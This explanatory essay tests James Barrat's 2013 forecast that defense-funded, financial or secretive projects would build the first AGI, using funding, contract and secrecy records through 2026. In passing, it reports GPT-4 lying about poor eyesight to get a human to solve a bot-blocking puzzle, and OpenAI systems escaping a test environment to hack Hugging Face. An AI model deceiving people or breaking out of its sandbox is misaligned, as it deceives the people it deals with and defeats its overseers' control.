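# James Barrat's 2013 forecast that defense-funded or secretive projects would build the first AGI

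## What Barrat forecast in 2013 and why

*Our Final Invention* (2013) is a popular book by James Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Barrat argues that researchers will build machines as intelligent as people, that these machines will quickly become far more intelligent, and that humanity may not survive the result. Among those developing AI, he pointed to technology companies that kept their work secret and to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. He expected the technology to be used in weapons and rivals to race each other for it. These views can be summarized as a forecast that the first human-level AI would come from a project funded by the defense or financial sectors, or from one that outsiders knew little about. This summary is firmer than Barrat's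 own wording, which matters when judging the forecast.

Barrat came to the subject as a reporter. In 2000, for a television film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Kurzweil and Brooks were optimistic about intelligent machines, but Clarke told him that people would lose the race with them, according to Macmillan Speakers, the publisher's lecture agency. Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, credits that conversation with changing Barrat's mind about AI. Barrat then began interviewing AI researchers, a method better suited to learning the goals of open projects than to finding hidden ones.

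### The ideas behind the forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and early readers of Barrat's book already defined it differently. The programmer John Walker (2013), in *Reading List*, also required self-awareness and the ability to pass for a human in conversation. AGI was then a small specialty. An early review in Scientific American, *Our Final Invention*, described a research field with its own society, journal and conference series. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human, and Barrat expected it soon after AGI.

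Barrat expected AGI soon because of an idea from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. The book's chapter on Good, which a technology site ran as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, sets out the reasoning from Good's 1965 paper. A machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Barrat calls this a simple and elegant proof, but it falls short of one because it doesn't establish how long each step takes or whether the steps get harder.

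The speed comes from Barrat's own story, which opens the book. In it, a fictional AI called the Busy Child rewrites its own program every few minutes, becoming 3 percent more intelligent each time. In two days it passes human level and becomes a thousand times more intelligent than any human. The arithmetic is correct, since a thousandfold gain at 3 percent compounded takes about 234 rewrites, or one about every twelve minutes for two days. But the result depends on the assumption that the gain from each rewrite never falls below 3 percent.

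If it holds, being slightly ahead is as good as being far ahead, because a rival one week behind would face a machine that had already finished improving itself. Barrat's "clear first-mover advantage" is the decisive lead that the first self-improving AI would give its owner. He writes that whoever controls ASI controls the world, but immediately adds that controlling ASI may be impossible.

### Who was supposed to get there first

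In the first chapter, Barrat lists Cycorp, Google, Novamente, Numenta, Self-Aware Systems, Vicarious Systems and DARPA as organizations advancing designs whose makers hope to reach human-level intelligence, some of them "within a little more than a decade". Six of the seven are companies, most of them small. Barrat doesn't rank DARPA ahead of the others, and in the next paragraph he says only that "some group or individual" will create AGI. Not all of the organizations were secretive. Vicarious advertised in its slogan that it was building software that thinks and learns like a human, and Numenta was open about the same ambition.

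Barrat discusses DARPA and the secretive firms at more length in chapters 3 and 4, "Looking into the future" and "The hard way". In a review of the book, Derrek Hopper reports that Barrat describes large corporations such as Google, universities, nations and "stealth companies" each spending millions of dollars a year on AI research. A stealth company hides its product, its methods or its existence during development. Whoever succeeds first stands to gain economically and militarily. Hopper also reports Barrat's observation that DARPA helps fund almost all AI research.

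That last observation supports the forecast less than it seems to. If DARPA funds part of nearly everything, almost any project that builds the first AGI will have received some DARPA money at some point, so the prediction that the first AGI will be "DARPA-funded" would come true almost automatically. The prediction is informative only if it means that defense money was the project's main support, or at least that the project would not have existed without it.

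The evidence for finance is the weakest. Barrat's list includes no bank, fund or trading firm. The publisher's blurb mentions that AI makes most of the trades on Wall Street, but that describes how people were using AI in 2013. The evidence is stronger if "financial" just means "for profit", because Barrat was emphatic about the profit motive.

Barrat does not say in any of these passages that a defense-funded, Wall Street or secret project would probably be first. That ranking is a later summary of the book, and although it reflects the book's mood fairly well, it is a stronger claim than Barrat made.

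Barrat's statements in interviews are even further from a forecast that defense-funded or secretive projects would build the first AGI. In Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, he calls AGI "job number one" for Google, IBM and many smaller companies, as well as for DARPA, the National Security Agency (NSA), and governments and companies abroad. (One of the smaller companies he names is "Deep Thought", perhaps a slip for DeepMind.) He says the main motivation is profit, because a virtual human brain at the price of a computer would be the most lucrative commodity in history, and buyers would set thousands of them to work on drugs, cancer research and weapons. He asks the reader to imagine "a half-dozen companies and nations" with computers that rival or surpass human intelligence, in as little as a decade.

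In the interview, Barrat lists companies first, gives money as the motive and expects several projects to succeed at about the same time. That last point is hard to reconcile with the book's Busy Child scenario, and he does not seem to have decided between them. If six organizations can reach human level at about the same time, then either the intelligence explosion takes longer than two days or the first-mover advantage is smaller than the book claims.

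### How the argument runs

Barrat argues in the book that people should worry most about military and secretive projects. His reasoning is roughly that the first AGI will confer an enormous advantage, which gives anyone who understands this a reason to conceal their progress. The richest backers want either military power or money, so he concludes that the first AGI will serve those ends and that someone will turn it into a weapon.

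The step from advantage to secrecy is the best developed part of Barrat's argument. He takes it from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer, who compared the pursuit of superintelligence with mutually assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side held back because an attack would destroy both. In the passage, which Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes* reproduces, many researchers are "secretly working" on technologies that could be catastrophic, as weapons scientists did, but with nothing to restrain them. Deterrence depended on each side knowing roughly what the other had. In the race for superintelligence, Barrat writes, "No one will know who is ahead, so everyone will assume someone else is." Each competitor therefore hurries, and none can risk stopping to check whether the hurry is justified.

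The same passage says that the winner of this "AI arms race" won't take all, but will be the first to face the Busy Child. Barrat can still expect a race despite this apparent contradiction of the first-mover advantage, because the competitors only need to believe in the advantage, even if he thinks they are all mistaken.

He also drew on Vinge and Good for the idea that nobody would stop. In a 1993 essay, Vinge argued that the economic and military advantages of automation are so compelling that a law against it merely ensures that someone else goes ahead. Good had opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but late in life he thought that "survival" should read "extinction". According to lines from the book that Roanoke College quotes, Good thought international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

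Barrat's evidence about motives is more circumstantial. He told Smithsonian magazine that many AI researchers win DARPA contracts and don't want to raise issues they consider political. Google and IBM won't share their secrets with competitors or the public, and the Department of Defense won't open its laboratories to China. This is plausible and explains why people might keep quiet about risks, but it doesn't show what a finished AGI would be for, because systems are often used for purposes other than those their funders had in mind. If profit really is the main motive, the natural conclusion is that the first AGI will be a commercial product.

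Barrat's claim about weapons rests on a separate idea, that AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. He compares it to nuclear fission, which can light cities or incinerate them. He cites 56 countries that had or were developing battlefield robots, and the NSA's use of data-mining tools on phone records and email. Each generation of the technology, he says, "will be weaponized". If he is right, a commercial laboratory's AGI would end up in military hands as surely as one built by DARPA. The weapons claim could therefore come true even if his claim about who builds AGI first is wrong, so the two should be scored separately.

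### What early reviewers made of it

*The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Berke's 2016 essay for the US Air Force's university press, identifies who builds AI as the central question of Barrat's book. While Kurzweil wanted to explain how people would build it, Barrat asked who would be motivated to build it and what their motives revealed about the goals they would program in. Berke writes that Barrat draws "sinister conclusions" from Google's secrecy, DARPA's funding aims and the problems that interest defense contractors and foreign governments. Barrat infers what these organizations must be doing from what they are like. Berke complains that the books by Barrat, Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom ignore earlier technologies whose feared outcomes never arrived. Nuclear weapons also inspired predictions of catastrophe, which deliberate cooperation, technical limits and safeguards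 helped to avert.

The inference is easiest to check in Google's case. In a review titled *Our Final Invention*, a blogger called Peter (2014) objects that Barrat insists Google must have an AGI project, although Peter Norvig, a senior Google researcher, denied it. Barrat's evidence was that Google would find something like AGI desirable. The blogger thinks the obvious conclusion is that Google wanted AGI but did not believe it yet had the skill to work on it usefully. Wanting AGI is very weak evidence of secretly building it, and a theory that discounts denials is hard to test.

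Ben Goertzel, whose company Novamente is on Barrat's list, had discussed the rumor about Google years earlier in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007) and doubted it. He thought AGI was a deep conceptual problem about the nature of cognition, and that a team focused on excellent code and masses of data would not solve it. Goertzel was a competitor, and his argument supports Norvig's side only if his theory of intelligence is right. As the 2014 review notes, Barrat was writing before Google bought DeepMind. The purchase gave Google a publicly known AGI effort.

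The same reviewer called superintelligence within hours the book's weakest claim and said many people who had worked on AGI dismissed it as too improbable to deserve much attention. He complained that Barrat showed little interest in the possibility that an AGI would take years to become superhuman. This objection is more serious than the one about Google, because those years would give competitors time to catch up, copy the AGI or steal it. That would weaken both the first-mover advantage and the reasons for extreme secrecy.

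Other readers accepted Barrat's picture of the field more readily. Walker divided AGI work into reasonably transparent academic and commercial projects, stealth companies or hidden divisions within companies, and efforts that governments funded or kept classified. He did not say which group was ahead, but he thought fear of an adversary getting there first would keep all of them going. The newspaper columnist Matt Miller, writing about Barrat, thought military uses guaranteed an arms race that the Pentagon and the Chinese were "already quietly engaged in". He also saw an equally competitive race among major firms. Miller keeps the two contests separate, while Barrat tends to call both a "race". In an arms race, rivals build up military capability in response to each other, which companies racing to sell a product need not do.

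### Claims that can be tested

The forecast comes apart into five claims, and Barrat held them with very different degrees of firmness.

| Claim | What Barrat said | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Defense money builds the first AGI | DARPA is working on AGI and funds part of almost all AI research | A contender and a common funder, with no ranking |
| Financial money builds it | Profit is the main motive | Firm on profit; no financial firm on the list |
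| The leading work is secret | Researchers are "secretly working", and Google must have a hidden project | Stated as fact, on thin evidence |
| AI becomes a weapon | Every generation will be weaponized | A flat prediction |
| There is an arms race | Nobody will know who is ahead, so everyone will hurry | Stated as already under way |

Barrat put no percentage on any of these forecasts. The closest he comes is an argument, reported by Berke, that any nonzero chance of AGI obliges people to take its risks seriously because the stakes are so high. That may be a good reason for caution, but it doesn't give a probability that can be scored.

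Barrat's dates for AGI are loose. "In as little as a decade", which is in both the publisher's blurb and the Smithsonian interview, gives an earliest date but no latest one. Barrat reported "a little more than a decade" as the hope of some AGI builders, and in the Smithsonian interview he also says simply "in this century". He gives both an earliest and a latest date only in a passage quoted by the Quicksilber blog in *Review: Our Final Invention* (2014), which describes AGI as "due out in the next decade or two". Counted from publication, that means 2023 to 2033, so the lack of an agreed AGI at the end of 2025, or in December 2026, would not have proved him wrong about timing. His claims about weapons and the arms race can be checked sooner, since he expected both on the way to AGI.

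## Whether defense or financial money built the leading AI systems

Companies funded by investors and sales built the leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The US military bought some of their products, but it founded none of the companies and supplied only a small part of their income. The forecast was somewhat more accurate about finance, because a Chinese hedge fund funded DeepSeek, whose models came within months of the best American ones.

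How much this counts against the forecast depends on what "defense-funded" means. In the strictest sense, the military starts a project and pays for it, as it did with the atomic bomb. In a much looser sense, it paid for earlier research that the project drew on. It might also invest in the company or buy its product. Barrat's observation that DARPA helps fund almost all AI research concerns the earlier research. His fear that AGI would serve military ends also requires the funder to have some say over what the system is for.

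### DARPA's record

Barrat had good historical reason to look at defense money. Many people regard the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic, as the first successful AI program. The Air Force paid for almost all of it, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). From the 1960s through the 1990s, DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI research. But a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation and salaries from industry funded the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. And for DARPA's first 10 to 15 years in the field, the researchers it paid felt largely free to ignore immediate applications, so its money did not reliably give the work a military purpose.

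Two DARPA efforts looked promising around 2013. One was CALO (Cognitive Agent that Learns and Organizes), an assistant for office workers that grew out of a program DARPA launched in 2003. According to Alspector and Dietterich's *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (2020), a history written with DARPA's support, CALO sorted email and documents, scheduled meetings and learned new procedures from demonstrations and verbal explanations. Its builders also got separately trained parts to learn from each other. If a user filed an email under a project, CALO used that label to train its document sorter on the attachments.

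CALO, a defense project, produced a famous AI system, Siri, which became a phone feature. The Army added CALO's procedure-learning tools to its command-post software, and some of the researchers helped found the startup Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. The original plan was for users and vendors to teach Siri new procedures, but the product released to the public was more limited and more robust.

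The other effort was SyNAPSE, which DARPA began in 2008 to develop chips that imitate the brain's neurons and synapses. Its best-known result was IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip, which had a million artificial neurons and ran on less than a tenth of a watt. TrueNorth went to research laboratories, but the leading AI developers trained their models on graphics processors and similar chips, which were far better suited to training large networks. Alspector and Dietterich recount that companies had also built specialized neural-network chips around 1990, with DARPA's help, and that ordinary digital processors overtook them.

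DARPA's strongest claim to credit for today's AI systems is that it funded neural networks, the technique behind them, before most people believed in it. It ran a neural network program for eight years from 1988 and started a deep learning program in 2009, three years before a deep network won a major image-recognition contest by a huge margin. But the transformer, the network design that language models use, came from Google researchers in 2017. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, Alspector and Dietterich wrote in a history supported by DARPA that extended conversation was among the tasks that had resisted machine learning, and that attempts to learn it from recorded conversations had largely failed. That assessment suggests DARPA was not secretly ahead of the companies.

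On the loosest reading, the forecast is correct, but that reading would also make every website "DARPA-funded" because the internet grew out of a DARPA network.

### Who paid for the leading developers

The stricter readings can be checked against the five American developers that were most prominent at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Early money | Later money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other technology figures (2015) | Subscriptions and business sales; Microsoft, SoftBank and other investors |
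| Anthropic | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other private investors (2021) | Business sales; Amazon, Google and other investors |
| Google DeepMind | Venture investors (from 2010), until Google bought it in 2014 | Google's revenue, mostly from advertising |
| xAI | Musk and private investors (2023) | Private investors, then SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026 |
| Meta | Its own advertising revenue | Its own advertising revenue |

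The table lists no military agency as a founder, and none is known to have been a significant investor in any of the five developers through 2025. Such investment did have a precedent, since In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA set up, had backed the company whose software became Google Earth. Several of the developers took money from the sovereign wealth funds of Gulf states, which is government money but not defense money.

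xAI is the awkward case. SpaceX launches military satellites and sells the Pentagon communications services, so since February 2026 some defense revenue has probably helped to pay for a leading developer. Still, SpaceX's largest business is selling internet access, and xAI had trained several generations of models before the purchase.

The difference in scale between defense and private funding matters more than any single investor. DARPA's entire budget is roughly $4 billion a year, and AI is only part of what it funds. Fortune reported in November 2026, based on a securities filing, that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. That implies operating costs of about $17.6 billion, or DARPA's annual budget about every three weeks. DARPA was not far ahead of private backers even in 2018, when it announced a $2 billion, five-year AI program.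 Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI alone the following year.

DARPA could not afford to train a leading model, so it could contribute at this scale only by funding ideas that companies then use, roughly as it did with neural networks. The Pentagon as a whole, with a budget more than 200 times DARPA's, could afford to train one but chose to buy from companies instead.

### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

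Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI already had leading models when they signed agreements with the Defense Department in 2025. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made its agreement with OpenAI in June and announced awards to all four companies in July, each with a ceiling of $200 million. CDAO (2025) called this a "commercial-first approach". The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out multistep tasks with some independence. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, describes the awards as two-year contracts.

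A ceiling is the most the government may pay, and the actual payments can be far smaller. When OpenAI's agreement was signed, the Pentagon committed just under $2 million, about one percent of the $200 million ceiling. Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) noted that the deal was due to finish by July 2026, unlike big Pentagon technology contracts that spread a large headline sum over many years. That suggested the rest of the money would come quickly. But HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, still listed only about $2 million committed as of March 31, 2026, and the end date had moved to June 2027. The Pentagon may have paid OpenAI through other agreements, and the record doesn't cover the other three companies.

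Even the full $200 million ceiling would have been small relative to the companies' revenue. Breaking Defense put it at 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI then claimed, and the $2 million actually committed equals less than two hours of that revenue. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, or $200 million roughly every 26 hours.

That last comparison slightly overstates the case against Barrat, because Anthropic was much smaller when it signed the contract. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Spread evenly over two years, the $200 million would be $25 million a quarter, or just under 2 percent of that revenue, which would have been useful but far from the company's main support.

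Anthropic's case also comes close to an experiment on whether a leading AI company needs defense money. Fortune (2026) reported that a public conflict with the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ended in late February 2026 with the apparent cancellation of Anthropic's federal contracts, including those with the Pentagon. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was still about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, which suggests that the company had not depended on defense money.

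Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT for $1 each (GSA, 2025). At that price OpenAI was subsidizing the government. The companies presumably valued these deals for the prestige and the larger sales that might follow. A customer can also gain influence out of proportion to what it pays, especially a government that can apply pressure in other ways, but having influence is different from having funded the technology.

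### Hedge funds and other financial backers

"Financial" is as ambiguous as "defense-funded". If it covers everyone who invests in the hope of a return, almost every leading developer qualifies, and the forecast amounts to little more than a claim that AI is expensive. The forecast is more interesting if it means that a bank, fund or trading firm will build AGI itself, presumably to trade with.

Most financial firms have invested in AI rather than built it. Goldman (2025) profiled Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher who was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund by age 23. The fund bets that AGI will arrive soon, and it profits if someone else builds it. Anthropic had a more direct link to the trading world in 2022, when it took about $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had also founded a trading firm. But the shares carried no voting rights, and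 FTX collapsed later that year.

DeepSeek is the hard case because, by the strictest test, a financial firm started an AGI project and paid for it. Its parent, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses machine learning to pick trades. High-Flyer's co-founder Liang Wenfeng had been buying computing power for years, and by 2021 the fund was building a cluster of about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. In April 2023 High-Flyer said it would set up a separate group to pursue AGI, and the group became DeepSeek that July. The fund paid for staff and research and provided access to its chips, and Liang did not rely on venture capital.

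DeepSeek also got close to the frontier. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, nearly matched o1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI had first released four months earlier. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for the model underlying R1 at about $5.6 million. This figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, so High-Flyer spent much more in total, although people often quoted it as the cost of catching up with OpenAI. DeepSeek stayed close behind the leading American developers through the end of 2025.

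The forecast's claim about finance might have looked prophetic if R1 had been a little better or American progress a little slower. It fits less well with what DeepSeek did next. High-Flyer had said the AGI work would be separate from its trading, and DeepSeek published its models for anyone to download, which a firm seeking a trading advantage would be unlikely to do. High-Flyer's profits made DeepSeek possible, but Liang seems to have used them more as a wealthy patron would than as a fund manager looking for better trades.

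In a post quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies the effects of AI, argues that financial markets are "almost by definition" the easiest place to make money quickly from a superhuman AI. He writes that the first lab to have one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could", and that making money this way would be better than charging developers for API access to use the model in their own software.

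Mollick's argument is about what a lab would do with AGI, so it applies to a commercial lab as much as to a hedge fund. The financial incentive to trade is real. Jane Street, one of the most successful trading firms, made about $20 billion in trading revenue in 2024 and kept most of it as profit, while Anthropic made an operating loss on $17 billion of sales in a single quarter. But large trades move prices against the trader, which limits how much even a perfect forecaster can earn. Secrecy would also make it harder for a lab to pay for the enormous computing power it needs, because it raises that money by showing investors and customers what its models can do. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* considers a milder form of hoarding, in which labs keep their best models for their own software products. Even that would probably wipe out their API revenue.

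A lab following Mollick's plan would also have little reason to keep losing money and asking investors for more, and the leading developers were still doing both in 2026. This makes it unlikely that any of them has been secretly funding itself by trading in financial markets for long, although a lab might raise money as cover or might have only just started trading.

### Whether anyone has built AGI

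Barrat's forecast can't be fully scored until an AGI exists. As of December 2026, no system is generally accepted as AGI, though several prominent people say it has arrived.

The most consequential claim came on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*), and Brockman did not claim that Astra met this definition. Asked whether he was making a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He said he personally thought "we're there", but OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

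Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been less guarded. He told a podcaster in March 2026 that AGI had already been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), and he said so again after Astra's release. Huang sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, and OpenAI sells the models, so both men have a commercial interest in whether AGI is considered achieved.

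A week after the release, the AGI Society, the field's research association, examined both claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test. Astra's results were strong but uneven. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests an AI on unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organization that runs the benchmark warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. OpenAI reported 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Those figures don't rule out that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, but they hardly demonstrate it.

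Other researchers disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, thinks it arrived years ago with the first large language models, because they could handle an open-ended range of tasks, however clumsily. He made the case in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig, who a decade earlier had denied that Google had an AGI project. Ben Goertzel, whose company was on Barrat's list, has used Astra and finds that it only does what he could do himself, but faster, and lacks a creative spark. Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), so he evidently doesn't think his company or OpenAI has it yet.

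Hassabis and Goertzel have the better case under the definition of AGI used here, which is matching human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Astra is far better than most people at some kinds of work but unreliable at others. OpenAI's most striking result that month, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra converted the proof into a form that a computer could check.

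The dispute over whether AGI has already arrived makes only a limited difference to the question of who paid for it. If AGI came with the early language models, companies such as OpenAI and Google built it. If it came with Astra, OpenAI built it with money from investors and customers. A defense project or a trading firm could be first only if AGI is still to come, and it would then have to overtake companies that already have the strongest models and are spending several times DARPA's budget every quarter. A government could also take over one of those companies shortly before it succeeded. The last stage of the work would then, strictly speaking, be defense-funded, even though private money had paid for nearly everything before it.

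## How secret the leading AI projects are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were building the most powerful AI in 2026, and they advertised it. But outsiders didn't know how these companies built their models, and often didn't know what the strongest ones could do. So whether Barrat was right about secrecy depends on what a project has to hide to count as secret.

A developer can hide a project's existence, its methods, the abilities of its strongest model, and that model's weights. The weights are the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Customers can use and test a model without having its weights, so keeping the weights private does not by itself hide what the model can do.

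The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic with two unusual cases: DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), an American startup with nothing for sale.

| Developer | Existence | Methods | Abilities of its strongest model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public | Mostly secret since 2023 | Partly secret | Secret, except for a few weaker models |
| Anthropic | Public | Mostly secret | Partly secret | Secret |
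| SSI | Public | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| DeepSeek | Public | Published in detail, without the training data | Public, as far as outsiders know | Published |

In 2013, Barrat suspected Google of hiding the existence of an AGI project. None of these four developers is keeping its project secret in this way.

### OpenAI's turn from openness

When OpenAI's founders announced it as a nonprofit in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. But in January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, wrote privately to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. Sutskever took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from the results, which didn't require sharing the science. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024,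 during a legal dispute with him.

OpenAI became more secretive in stages. In February 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then published the weights nine months later. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a long paper that gave the model's size and the mix of training data, but it kept the weights private and sold access. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, the hardware, the computing power, the makeup of the data or the training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that the earlier openness had been wrong.

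Yet OpenAI also published a long account of how GPT-4 behaved in safety tests. In one, run by an outside group, the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. OpenAI was more willing to reveal embarrassing behavior than to say how it had made the model, and other leading American developers have mostly done the same.

OpenAI became somewhat more open again in August 2025, when it released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, which were weaker than its best. In early December 2026, OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, listed 59 models from OpenAI, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026). The cheapest was one of the gpt-oss models, while the newest, GPT-6.2 Sol Pro, had closed weights.

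### A secretive startup and the Chinese open models

SSI most resembles the stealth companies that worried Barrat. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded SSI that June to build a safe superintelligence without releasing lesser products first. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Press reports put the investment at $5 billion.

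SSI had no revenue at the time and kept its research confidential, but much about it was public. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, listed its founders, its offices in California and Tel Aviv, the $7 billion it had already raised and the 33 people who named it as their employer on LinkedIn. Yu Yang's *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026) reported that SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips. Nvidia got a rare look at the research before it invested. Even a company this secretive has to show its work to somebody to get billions of dollars and a large share of the world's best chips.

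In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI might be about to show its first product. If SSI did build the first AGI, Barrat would have been right that the methods and abilities would be secret, although the project's existence was not. SSI seems unlikely to get there first, since all the money it had raised before Nvidia's investment would have covered Anthropic's operating costs for about five weeks in late 2026. But Sutskever is betting that a different approach to learning will matter more than scale, and nobody outside the company can check how that is going.

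DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models along with papers on how it built them. For the model underlying R1, it gave the size (671 billion parameters), the amount of training text and the hours of chip time. It did not release the training text, so others can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, also publishes weights, while Alibaba has published many models but kept some of its strongest closed. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that publication is irreversible, because developers lose control of the weights once they are out.

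These releases suggest that the American companies' secret methods give them less of an advantage than one might expect. The best open models trail the best closed ones by months, even though their developers have had less access to advanced chips. If OpenAI or Anthropic had a hidden technique that could win Barrat's race outright, their released models should lead by more. An unreleased model could still be much further ahead.

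### What the companies kept back in 2026

Developers usually have a stronger model than the ones they sell, if only because they have to test a model before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before the public could use it. In July 2026 outsiders learned of one such unreleased model by accident, when OpenAI's systems got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the systems were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, Yu reports.

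A release doesn't always include all of a model's capabilities. OpenAI said its Astra model would soon be broadly available, but that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The strongest evidence of secrecy at the leading AI projects is a joint statement that OpenAI and Anthropic released on December 5, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The companies disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around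 their most capable models.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them endangered nobody, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on.

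The joint statement includes no direct explanation of why the companies withheld the details, but the contrast with July suggests that they wanted to avoid helping attackers. Barrat's explanation fits less well, because he expected developers to hide their progress to protect a decisive lead. A company doing that would be unlikely to announce that its unreleased models can find flaws in the internet's cryptography. Still, the companies made the discoveries "in recent months", so they and the government knew about a serious weakness for some time before the public did. Outsiders still can't judge how capable the models are, because they don't know what the models broke or how quickly. This is close to the situation Barrat feared, except that private companies made the discovery and took it to the state.

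### The government as gatekeeper

Until the summer of 2026, companies decided who saw a new model early. In April, Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to a small group of partners because of the model's hacking abilities. A White House executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Developers would also work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

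Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those living in the United States, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026). On June 26 the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide by July 1, after the department relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

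Lawfare called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security considered the order's breadth unprecedented and noted that the government does not publish such letters.

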